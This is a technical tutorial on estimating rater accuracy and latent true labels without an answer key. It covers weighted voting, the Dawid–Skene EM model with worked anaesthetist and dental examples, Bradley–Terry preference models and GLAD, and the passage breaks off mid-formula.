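# Estimating rater reliability without an answer key: the Dawid–Skene model applied to demonstrations and preferences

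## Judging raters when the right answers are unknown

When several people judge the same items and no answer key exists, a statistician must estimate both the correct answer for each item and how often each person gives it. Biostatisticians studied this problem first, because diagnostic tests and doctors' opinions often conflict and no definitive test can settle the disagreement. Online crowdsourcing, in which organisations pay large numbers of strangers small sums to label images or text, later made the problem common in machine learning. It now also arises in training robots and language models, which learn from recorded human actions and from human choices between two outputs.

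A rater is a person or machine that labels or compares items. The latent truth is the unobserved correct answer that each item is assumed to have in a statistical model.

Suppose three radiologists examine the same X-ray, and one marks a suspicious region as malignant while the other two mark it as benign. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), who worked on software that learns to detect cancer from such images, explain in *Learning From Crowds* why the disagreement usually goes unresolved. Only a biopsy could settle it, and a biopsy is expensive, invasive, potentially dangerous and sometimes inconclusive. Developers therefore train their software on the opinions of radiologists, who range from leading specialists to novices.

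### Counting votes and setting test questions

The obvious rule is the majority vote, which here gives "benign". Condorcet began the rigorous study of this rule in 1785, and it works very well under good conditions. If eleven raters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and err independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. But the rule treats all raters as equally good. Raykar and colleagues point out that if several novices all make the same mistake on an image, they outvote a single true expert.

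An organiser can test which raters are experts by using gold-standard questions, which are items whose answers the organiser already has. These are usually hidden among the ordinary items so that raters cannot tell them apart. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes them as a fundamental and widely used form of quality control. Organisers can also make the questions visible by telling raters after each one whether they got it right. When Hettiachchi and colleagues paid crowd workers to draw boxes around faces in photographs, they tried five standard ways of raising quality, including bonuses and higher pay for harder images. Only the visible questions helped, and a refined version raised the accuracy of the boxes by 7.5% over a baseline without them.

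Every test question uses up an answer that the rater could have given on an item of real interest. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the trade-off for numerical estimates such as prices, assuming that each rater has a constant personal bias. If each item of interest receives r answers, each rater first answers k test questions, and σ² is the variance of the random noise in a single answer, the expected squared error is

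(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k).

More test questions shrink the second factor, but for a fixed total number of answers they also lower r. The best number of test questions per rater, k, is close to the square root of the number of answers each rater will give, so a rater who gives 100 answers should get nine or ten test questions. That result holds for numerical estimates, and the best number for yes-or-no labels may differ.

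The supply of test questions is a harder limit. If the pool is small, questions recur and workers learn to spot them. Organisers also tend to use crowds when true answers are hard to get. In the radiology example, each test question requires a biopsy.

### Agreement statistics

Without test questions, many projects report how often their raters agree. The raw figure can flatter, because two raters who both answer "benign" almost every time will agree often whatever they see. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar correction, is

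κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa's correction for chance can be severe when one label dominates. *AStockArena* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that make investment decisions, compared two sets of annotations on 1,293 items, nearly all of which both annotators called coherent. The labels matched on 1,221 items, or 94.4%, but chance agreement was 89.1%, so kappa was only 0.49. With the labels grouped slightly differently, kappa was 0.483, while Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance, was 0.938 on the same data. The annotation could therefore seem mediocre or excellent, depending on which statistic is reported.

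Neither statistic uses the correct answers. Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), and so do two who are each wrong 90% of the time. Raters who share a misconception can agree on every question and still be wrong on all of them.

Raters who often disagree can still produce good final answers. Any two of the eleven raters above agree only 58% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.16 on evenly balanced questions, but their majority vote is right on 92% of items. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, a study of word-sense labelling, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) call standard agreement measures "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality collection of labels.

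### The best vote when accuracies are known

If we knew how accurate each rater is, we could derive the best way to combine their votes in a few steps. Let Y = +1 if the region is malignant and Y = −1 if it is benign, with both equally likely beforehand. Rater i casts a vote xᵢ, also +1 or −1, and is right with the same probability pᵢ on every item. This is the one-coin model, the simplest model of reliability. We also assume conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, knowing one rater's errors doesn't help predict another's.

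If the truth is "malignant", each rater who voted "malignant" did so with probability pᵢ, and each who voted "benign" did so with probability 1 − pᵢ. By conditional independence, the probability of the whole set of votes is the product of these terms. If the truth is "benign", the two kinds of term change places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds in favour of "malignant", and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

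log [ P(Y = +1 | votes) / P(Y = −1 | votes) ] = Σᵢ xᵢ log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ).

When the sum is positive, "malignant" is the more probable answer. No rule makes fewer errors on average than always choosing the more probable answer. Each rater's vote counts in proportion to the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982.

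If the three radiologists have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the first gets a weight of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the others get log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 each. The two weaker raters' weights sum to 0.81, so the first always outvotes them. Their answers still affect how confident one should be in the first rater's answer.

| Second and third raters | Total weight behind the first rater's answer | Probability that the first rater is right |
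|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the first | 3.01 | 0.95 |
| One agrees, one disagrees | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Both disagree | 1.39 | 0.80 |

The X-ray in the example belongs in the last row. The majority says "benign", but "malignant" is the right answer with probability 0.8. Over many images, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. The simple majority is right only 79% of the time, less often than the first radiologist alone.

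*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one rater decides alone when that rater's weight is at least the sum of all the other raters' weights. An accuracy of about 0.69 is enough when the other two raters are at 0.6. Overruling one rater at 0.9 takes six raters at 0.6 who all vote the same way. The paper also shows that the simple majority is the best rule when all raters are equally accurate, and it extends the weights to questions with K possible answers. If a rater's mistakes are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong answers, the weight becomes log( (K − 1)p / (1 − p) ).

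On yes-or-no questions, a rater with an accuracy of 0.5 gets a weight of zero, and one below 0.5 gets a negative weight. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that a consistently wrong expert is useful because one can take the opposite answer. A rater who is right 10% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, if we know which is which.

The formula assumes equal starting odds and independent votes. If the starting odds are unequal, adding their logarithm to the sum corrects for this. If only one region in a hundred is malignant, that term is −4.60, so even three votes for "malignant", which add 3.01, leave "benign" more likely. Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption, and it does fail in practice. For example, Raykar and colleagues note that an advanced cancer is so easy to see that almost every radiologist gives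 it the same label.

The log-odds weight can become infinite when a rater's accuracy is estimated from a short test. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 0.59 probability of answering all of five test questions correctly, which gives an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight. For such short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight never exceeds 0.5, so a single outstanding rater cannot improve the result as much as with the log-odds weight.

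### Demonstrations and preferences

Labels are one of three kinds of human data that raise this problem, and demonstrations are another. A demonstration is a recording of a person or machine, called the demonstrator, performing a task such as steering a robot arm. It pairs the state of the world at each moment with the action the demonstrator took. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes two uses for demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, that would explain the actions. Behavioural cloning fits a function directly from states to actions, as one would train a classifier on labelled images.

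Behavioural cloning treats the recorded action as the right answer. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the assumption that the expert acts optimally. The standard method minimises the average error over all recorded state-action pairs, so a clumsy demonstrator's actions count as much as a skilled one's. When demonstrators differ, squared error pulls the learner towards the mean of the conflicting actions and absolute error towards the median, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the mean is to drive straight into it. The median of a single left-or-right command behaves like a majority vote, but a robot's action has many components, and taking the median of each separately can produce a movement that nobody demonstrated. Actions also differ from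 diagnoses in that conflicting ones, such as steering left and steering right, may both be correct.

Pairwise preferences are the third kind of data. A rater sees two options, for instance two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents as follows. Each option i has a score rᵢ, and the probability that a rater prefers i to j is

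P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

An option is chosen with probability 0.5 if the two scores are equal, 0.73 if its score is higher by 1, and 0.95 if it is higher by 3. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A reward model is a learned function that produces these scores, commonly a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the recorded choices, which pushes the chosen option's score above the rejected one's. Developers then train an agent or a language model to produce outputs that score highly.

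In this form the model describes one kind of rater for everybody. To let raters differ, researchers multiply the score difference by a rationality coefficient β, which may take a different value βₖ for each rater k:

P(rater k prefers i to j) = σ( βₖ (rᵢ − rⱼ) ).

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from preferences, uses the coefficient to build simulated teachers (raters whose comparisons train an agent). At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and in the limit of infinite β it always picks the higher-scoring option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) restricts β to zero and above, with β = 1 giving the plain Bradley–Terry model. In the formula, β can also be negative, which describes a rater who tends to choose the lower-scoring option.

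The coefficient β is closely related to the log-odds weight. When two options' scores differ by Δ, a rater with coefficient β picks the better one with probability σ(βΔ), so the log-odds of picking it are βΔ. A rater with β = 2.20 is therefore right 90% of the time when the scores differ by 1, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.1. The one-coin model would give that rater the same accuracy on every pair.

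*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), which applies the same coefficient β to both demonstrations and comparisons, finds that setting it too high is especially harmful. A learner that overrates its teacher mistakes careless choices for deliberate ones. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) gives each teacher a separate coefficient but assumes the values are known. Estimating them is harder, because the data determine only the product of β and the score difference. Doubling every coefficient and halving every score predicts the same choices. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows that the ratios between teachers' coefficients can be recovered if the teachers compare the same pair. If one teacher picks the better option 88% of the time and another 62%, the first has about four times the coefficient of the second, whatever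 the scale of the scores, but this calculation requires already knowing which option is better.

### Weights need accuracies, and accuracies need answers

We could use the log-odds rule to label the X-ray if we knew how accurate each radiologist was. But to measure their accuracy, we would have to compare their labels with the truth, which is what the vote was meant to find. Raykar and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". The same problem arises with demonstrators, whose skill we could measure if we knew the right actions, and with teachers, whose coefficients we could estimate if we knew the scores. A few gold-standard questions solve it where we can obtain them. Otherwise, we can only judge raters by comparing their answers with everyone else's, and Liu and colleagues observe that scoring people this way assumes the majority is right. In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate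 the answers and the error rates together, using the EM algorithm to alternate between the two.

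## 1979: Dawid and Skene's model of observer error

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed their method for patients' medical records, in which many entries rest on a doctor's judgement. The method works for any fixed set of categories, such as a four-point scale or the answers to a yes-or-no question.

Their example data came from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a scale from 1 to 4, using a standard form for each patient. The first anaesthetist rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four rated them once, so each patient has seven ratings. All seven agree for only 16 patients. The first anaesthetist's own three ratings differed for 13 of the 45 patients, so taking one anaesthetist as the standard would not have settled the matter.

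### One confusion matrix per rater

Dawid and Skene gave each rater a confusion matrix, a table that lists, for each true answer, the probability of each answer the rater might report. A confusion matrix can describe a doctor who is reliable on healthy patients but unreliable on sick ones, which the one-coin model cannot do because it gives each rater a single accuracy.

In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) fitted the model to five dentists' X-ray readings of the same teeth. All five saw no decay in 1,880 teeth, and in another 789 only the fifth dentist saw any. According to the fitted matrices, the first four dentists were highly accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at recognising decay than health, a difference that a single accuracy per dentist would have hidden.

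To write the model down, let i stand for an item, j for a rater and k for one of K categories.

- πₖ is the frequency of class k, meaning the proportion of items whose true answer is k.
- θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that rater j reports l when the true answer is k. These numbers form rater j's confusion matrix, with one row for each true answer, and each row sums to 1.
- yᵢⱼ is the answer that rater j gave on item i.

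An item belongs to class k with probability πₖ, and each rater's answer then follows the probabilities in row k of that rater's matrix. If the raters err independently once the truth is fixed, the probability that item i belongs to class k and receives the answers it did is

πₖ Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ).

Nobody observes the class, so the probability of the answers alone is the sum of this product over all K classes. Multiplying across items gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole data set for a given choice of parameters:

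L(π, θ) = Πᵢ Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ).

A rater who skipped an item contributes no factor for it, and one who rated it three times contributes three. Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the π and θ that maximize L.

Each rater's matrix has K(K − 1) free probabilities, because the last entry in a row follows from the others. With five anaesthetists and four categories, there are 60 of these probabilities and three free class frequencies to estimate from 315 ratings.

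Once the parameters are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an item belongs to each category. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two raters label an item "1" and a third labels it "2".

| Rater | Answer | Probability of that answer if the truth is 1 | Probability of that answer if the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
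| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the entries in each column together, and then by the class frequency, gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for category 2. Dividing each by their sum yields probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89, so the majority is probably wrong. The unequal class frequencies explain only part of this, since category 1 would have a probability of only 0.34 even if the frequencies were equal. The third rater's answer is eight times as likely under category 2 as under category 1, while the other two answers together favour category 1 by only about four to one.

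An answer therefore matters only as far as its probability differs between the rows of the matrix. Passonneau and Carpenter give the example of a rater who answers "1" 90% of the time, whatever the true category. If 90% of the items belong to category 1, this rater is right on 82% of them. But the two rows of the rater's matrix are identical, so the rater's answers multiply both products by the same number and have no effect on the result. Conversely, a rater who leans towards one end of a scale may often be wrong and rarely agree with colleagues, yet still be informative, because the matrix records the direction of the errors.

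### The EM algorithm

Dawid and Skene began with the case in which the true answers are known, so each observer's matrix can be estimated by counting. If an anaesthetist saw 20 patients who truly belong to class 2, and rated one as 1, fifteen as 2 and four as 3, the second row of the matrix is (0.05, 0.75, 0.20, 0). When the true answers are unknown, the EM algorithm (expectation-maximization) alternates between estimating the answers from the matrices and re-estimating the matrices from the answers. The first estimate of the answers is commonly the share of votes that each category received on each item.

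The E-step holds the parameters fixed and applies Bayes' rule. It computes Tᵢₖ, the probability that item i belongs to class k given its ratings:

Tᵢₖ = πₖ Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ Πⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ).

The M-step holds these probabilities fixed and improves the parameters. If the true class of item i were k, the item would add log πₖ + Σⱼ log θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) to the logarithm of the joint probability of truths and ratings. Since the class is uncertain, the M-step weights each possible contribution by its probability and maximises the expected total:

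Q = Σᵢ Σₖ Tᵢₖ [ log πₖ + Σⱼ log θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) ].

Each row of each matrix appears in a separate part of Q. For row k of rater j, let c(l) be the sum of Tᵢₖ over the items that rater j labelled l. The relevant part of Q is Σₗ c(l) log θⱼ(k, l), and the row must sum to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one entry to another cannot increase the total, so the slope c(l) / θⱼ(k, l) must be the same for every entry above zero. The entries are therefore proportional to c(l), and the same argument applies to the class frequencies. With I items in all,

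θⱼ(k, l) = c(l) / Σₘ c(m) and πₖ = (1/I) Σᵢ Tᵢₖ.

The counting is the same as before, but with fractions of patients. A patient with a 0.6 probability of belonging to class 2 and a 0.4 probability of belonging to class 1 counts as 0.6 of a patient in the class 2 row and 0.4 in the class 1 row.

No round of these two steps can lower the likelihood. To see why, write aᵢₖ for the product πₖ Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ), so that item i contributes log Σₖ aᵢₖ to the log-likelihood. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Hence, for any probabilities Tᵢₖ that sum to 1 over the classes,

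log Σₖ aᵢₖ ≥ Σₖ Tᵢₖ log( aᵢₖ / Tᵢₖ ).

The E-step makes Tᵢₖ proportional to aᵢₖ, so the two sides are equal. Summed over items, the right-hand side differs from Q only by a term that does not involve the parameters, so the M-step maximizes the right-hand side when it maximizes Q. The log-likelihood is never below the right-hand side, so it cannot decrease. Dawid and Skene describe EM as a "slow but sure" way to reach the estimates.

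That guarantee applies to each step but doesn't ensure that EM reaches the best solution. The log-likelihood can have several peaks, and the starting point determines which one EM climbs. EM can also stall at a point that isn't a peak. If every item starts with the same class probabilities, all the rows of each rater's matrix come out identical. The ratings then carry no information, so the next E-step returns the same probabilities. Starting from vote shares avoids this. It also favours the solution in which most raters are right over one that fits equally well but reverses every answer and every rater's quality.

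EM also can never revise an estimate of zero. If the estimate of θⱼ(k, l) is zero, every item that rater j labelled l has zero probability of belonging to class k, so the next count for that entry is zero as well.

### Three raters and ten items

A small example with two equally common classes and one-coin raters shows both the method and this pitfall. Raters A, B and C label ten items. All three agree on six, C disagrees with the other two on three, and B disagrees with the other two on one.

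The algorithm starts from the majority vote. A agrees with the majority on all ten items, B on nine and C on seven, so the first M-step gives accuracies of 1, 0.9 and 0.7. The next E-step uses the log-odds weights for known accuracies. A's weight is infinite, so every item receives A's answer with probability 1. These are also the majority answers, so the M-step returns the same three accuracies and the algorithm stops after one round. If B and C later both disagreed with A on a new item, their votes would have no effect on the result.

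These accuracies and their mirror image make the ten items' ratings more probable than any others do, so a better search would not help. The problem is maximum likelihood itself, which estimates A's error rate as zero because A agreed with the majority on all ten items.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a few imaginary answers to each rater's record before calculating accuracy. With one right and one wrong answer added, accuracy becomes 11/12 (0.917) for A, 10/12 (0.833) for B and 8/12 (0.667) for C. Their odds of being right are 11 to 1, 5 to 1 and 2 to 1. When C disagrees with the other two, the odds for the majority answer are 11 × 5 / 2 = 27.5 to 1. When B disagrees, they are 11 × 2 / 5 = 4.4 to 1.

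These figures come from scoring the raters as if the majority vote were the truth. Further rounds of EM, with the same two imaginary answers added each time, correct for this. The item on which B dissents now counts as only about 0.81 of a success for A, which lowers A's estimated accuracy and, in turn, the odds on that item. The estimates settle at 0.872, 0.838 and 0.647.

| Ratings | Items | Odds for the majority answer, first round | Odds after EM settles |
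|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 6 | 110 to 1 | 65 to 1 |
| C alone dissents | 3 | 27.5 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| B alone dissents | 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

With these final accuracies, B and C could narrowly outvote A on a new item, with a probability of 0.58 that they are right. The estimates in this example converge slowly, with each change in A's accuracy a little over a third of the one before. Data sets with more ambiguous items can need many more rounds.

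In Bayesian terms, the imaginary answers are a prior distribution, which describes what one believes about raters before seeing their ratings. Passonneau and Carpenter add only a small fraction of a count. Pullin and colleagues use a stronger default, roughly eight imaginary answers for each row of each matrix, 60% of them correct. They warn that this would be too optimistic for a task with a hundred categories. The choice of prior matters most for rare classes, where a rater may have fewer real answers than imaginary ones.

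### What the anaesthetists' ratings showed

Dawid and Skene's estimates put 18 patients in class 1, 19 in class 2, five in class 3 and three in class 4. Most of the class probabilities were 0 or 1. *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, which reanalyses the data, describes such certainty as very unlikely given how much the anaesthetists disagreed. Its main example is patient 36, who received four ratings of 3 and three of 4. The 1979 estimates put this patient in class 4 with probability 1, although the anaesthetists used that category least and agreed on it unanimously for only one patient, number 11.

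The 1979 assignments show the same problem as the ten-item example. Under them, the second anaesthetist rated all five class-3 patients 3 and all three class-4 patients 4, so the estimated probability that this anaesthetist would rate a class-3 patient 4 is zero. Under that estimate, no patient whom this anaesthetist rated 4 can belong to class 3, however many colleagues gave a 3. Patient 2 ended up in class 4 this way, despite five ratings of 3 and only two of 4.

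With the same ratings, EM could also converge to a different answer from a different starting point. Suppose it starts with patient 11 alone in class 4. Every anaesthetist gave that patient a 4, so each one's estimated error rate for class 4 is zero, and a single rating of 3 is enough to exclude a patient from the class. Patients 2 and 36 could then never enter it.

Pullin and colleagues refitted the model with their default prior. They drew thousands of plausible sets of parameters and averaged the results, instead of seeking the single best set. The estimated class frequencies were 0.38, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.08. The first anaesthetist had a 0.86 probability of rating a class 1 patient correctly (90% interval 0.79 to 0.93) and a 0.10 probability of rating such a patient 2. All five anaesthetists seemed fairly accurate, and their errors were typically one point on the scale.

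The refitted model assigned 40 of the 45 patients to a class with near certainty. The other five are listed below, with the first anaesthetist's three ratings first. Only four patients changed class between the two analyses, and all four are among these five.

| Patient | Ratings | Class in 1979 | Class in the 2023 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 3; 4, 3, 3, 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2; 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
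| 12 | 2, 2, 2; 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 36 | 4, 3, 3; 4, 3, 4, 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 38 | 2, 3, 2; 3, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 |

The 1979 estimate put patient 3 in class 2 with certainty, while the refit gave probabilities of 0.60 for class 2 and 0.40 for class 1. The refit's result is easier to believe, since the patient received four ratings of 2 and three of 1. It is unclear whether the refit is also right to move the other four patients, because no record of their true condition exists. Only about three patients are in class 4, so the prior outweighs most anaesthetists' actual ratings in the class 4 row.

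Averaging over many sets of parameters also made a difference. When Pullin and colleagues instead looked for the single most probable set under the same prior, the estimates again moved towards 0 and 1. This is largely because, with four categories, the default prior adds only about 0.07 of a rating to each wrong answer in this search, so it does little to prevent estimates of zero.

Pullin and colleagues also used the anaesthetists' data to test whether the many parameters of full confusion matrices improve prediction. They compared the full version with a simpler one in which each rater has one accuracy per class and spreads errors evenly over the wrong answers. They estimated how well each version would predict the ratings of a patient left out of the fitting. The full version scored −234.0 and the simpler one −245.7, a difference of 11.7 with a standard error of 3.2. Higher scores are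 better, so the full version did better, although Pullin and colleagues describe the simpler version as slightly preferred. An advantage for the full version makes sense because the anaesthetists' errors fell mostly on neighbouring categories.

### The model's assumptions

The model assumes that every item has one true answer, and that this answer is among the categories the raters use. Tooth decay fits this assumption better than health before surgery, which probably varies by degrees. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining ratings from language models acting as judges, analyses the case where true quality is continuous. As the number of items grows, Dawid and Skene's estimate converges to whichever class model comes closest to the actual distribution of ratings, so more data improve the approximation but don't make the model correct. The assumption of one true answer fails more seriously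 for questions on which raters legitimately differ.

The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, the ratings don't depend on each other. Dawid and Skene applied this assumption to the first anaesthetist's three readings, which may not have been independent. Under the model, one answer to a yes-or-no question from a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 changes the odds by a factor of 9. Three identical answers change them by a factor of 729, even if the rater just remembered the first one. All five anaesthetists also read the same form, so a mistake on it could mislead them all, and their agreement would then look like strong evidence.

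The model assumes that errors depend on nothing about an item except its true class, so a faint tumour and an obvious one are equally hard to recognise. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that the model therefore misses important features of real rating data, and they add a difficulty term for each item. Differences in difficulty also undermine the assumption that raters make errors independently. Suppose two raters are always right on 80% of items and guess on the other 20%. Each has an accuracy of 0.9, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of items, but they are both wrong on 5%. Passonneau and Carpenter report that annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names.

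Each rater's matrix must also stay the same throughout. Learning, fatigue or a change of standards would violate this, and the first anaesthetist's ratings show a slight sign of such a change. In the published order, the second reading was higher than the first for eight patients and lower for one. For seven of those eight, the third reading returned to the original category. Random slips should go in both directions, so the anaesthetist may have applied a different standard on the second occasion. Dawid and Skene fitted a single matrix to all three readings.

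Finally, different raters must judge enough of the same items. Suppose one doctor alone reads 100 X-rays and calls 20 malignant. The doctor could be perfect, with 20% of the X-rays malignant, or could be choosing "malignant" at random one time in five. The ratings are equally likely under both explanations, and only other raters' answers on the same X-rays can help tell them apart. Each class also needs enough items that several raters have judged. The anaesthetists all rated every patient, but so few patients belonged to class 4 that the ratings gave little evidence of how well anyone recognised it.

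## 2009 to 2018: online crowds, hard items and learned classifiers

Dawid and Skene had seven ratings of every patient, from five doctors. Thirty years later, researchers could put such questions to hundreds of strangers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where workers choose small tasks to do for small payments. In *Distributed Labeling of Massive Datasets*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) quoted a price of two cents for labeling 25 images. At that rate, a million labels would cost $800.

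The new data contained far fewer judgements per rater. In one widely used set of 800 sentence pairs, 164 workers judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Each pair received ten judgements, but Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, report that the median worker judged only 20 pairs. For collections of millions of images, Whitehill and colleagues expected two or three labels per image. Some workers also submit random answers when a task is too hard for them, because they are paid for each task they finish and nobody holds an answer key, as Li and Yu (2014) point out in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*.

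### How many numbers describe a rater

Li and Yu set out three versions of Dawid and Skene's model, which differ in how many numbers describe each rater. With K possible answers, the counts are as follows.

| Version | Numbers per rater | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-coin: a single accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One accuracy per class, errors spread evenly | K | 2 | 4 | 10 |
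| Full confusion matrix | K(K − 1) | 2 | 12 | 90 |

On yes-or-no questions, the last two versions are the same. Each rater's two numbers are sensitivity (the probability of answering "yes" when the truth is "yes") and specificity (the probability of answering "no" when the truth is "no").

The anaesthetists supplied five ratings for each unknown number. A crowd worker who answers 20 questions with ten possible answers supplies 20 ratings for 90 unknown numbers, so each row of the matrix is estimated from about two answers. If the worker is right 70% of the time, both answers in a given row will be right with probability 0.49. When both are right, maximum likelihood sets every error rate in that row to zero, and EM can never revise a zero. Li and Yu describe the full matrix as flexible but prone to overfitting on small data sets, which means that it fits chance patterns in the sample.

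When one class is rare, there may be too little data to estimate even two numbers per rater. In Raykar and Yu's simulations, majority voting ranked the items better than EM when few items were positive, because so few positives give little evidence about any rater's sensitivity.

### GLAD: hard items and negative expertise

All three versions treat items of the same class as equally hard. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dropped that assumption for yes-or-no questions. Their model, GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), gives rater j an expertise αⱼ and item i an easiness eᵢ, which is always positive:

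P(rater j is right on item i) = σ(αⱼ eᵢ).

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. A rater with α = 1 is right 95% of the time on an item with e = 3, but only 55% of the time when e = 0.2. A rater with α = 0 is guessing. Expertise can also be negative. A rater with α = −1 is wrong 95% of the time on the easier item, perhaps out of malice or because they reversed the meaning of the instructions.

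The formula has the same form as the one for a rater's rationality coefficient, with easiness in place of the score difference. It also has the same problem of scale, which Whitehill and colleagues solve with priors on both α and easiness. Their prior for α is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it also favours solutions where most raters are right over the mirror-image solutions where most are wrong.

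GLAD estimates its parameters by EM. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and xᵢⱼ is +1 or −1 according to rater j's label, the E-step gives log-odds of

eᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ αⱼ

in favour of the +1 answer. Easiness multiplies the whole sum, so once the α values are fixed it cannot change which answer wins. It changes how confident the model is, and therefore how much credit or blame each rater receives in the next step.

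The M-step has no simple counting formula, so the algorithm climbs the slope of the expected log-likelihood. Let qᵢⱼ be the probability, according to the last E-step, that rater j labelled item i correctly. Leaving the priors aside, the slopes are

Σᵢ (qᵢⱼ − σ(αⱼ eᵢ)) eᵢ for αⱼ, and Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ − σ(αⱼ eᵢ)) αⱼ for eᵢ.

A rater's estimated expertise rises if the rater has been right more often than the model predicted, and differences from the prediction count for more on easy items. An item's estimated difficulty falls if skilled raters did better on it than predicted.

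To test whether difficulty matters, Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters labelling 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. All the raters were right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but this seems to be reversed, since a majority of such raters would almost never be wrong. With two good raters and 48 bad ones, majority voting should fail on roughly 10% of the images, close to the reported 11.2%.

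On that reading, a single accuracy per rater gives the bad raters too much weight on hard images, because the easy images raise their average. Over all images, the bad raters are right 77% of the time and the good ones 97.5%, so a good rater's vote gets three times the weight of a bad one's. It should get 18 times the weight on the hard images, which are the only ones in dispute.

In a smaller test with real raters, twenty Mechanical Turk workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were "Duchenne" smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes. Two certified experts supplied the reference answers. GLAD matched those answers on 125 photographs and majority voting on 115, while answering "no" every time would have matched 102. When Whitehill and colleagues added labels that tended to be wrong, majority voting became much less accurate. GLAD gave the raters behind those labels negative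 expertise and counted each of their answers as evidence for the opposite answer.

Whitehill and colleagues note that the raters can be computer programs as well as people. In *AGORA*, all of them are.

### Raters who are good at different things

GLAD places all items on one scale from hard to easy, so a picture that is hard for one rater is hard for everyone. It also cannot describe a rater who leans towards "yes". *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) addressed both limits by giving each item and rater a vector, or list of numbers. Robotics researchers later applied the same model to demonstrations.

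The model describes a label in four steps:

1. Item i has a true class, yes or no.
2. The class and chance together produce a vector xᵢ of visible features, such as the length of a bird's neck and the colour of its plumage. Each feature follows a bell curve centred on +1 for "yes" items and −1 for "no" items.
3. Rater j sees xᵢ with some random noise added, less of it if the rater is competent.
4. The rater weighs the features in a personal way, adds them up and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a personal threshold.

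Averaging over the noise gives

P(rater j answers "yes" on item i) = Φ(wⱼ · xᵢ − τⱼ),

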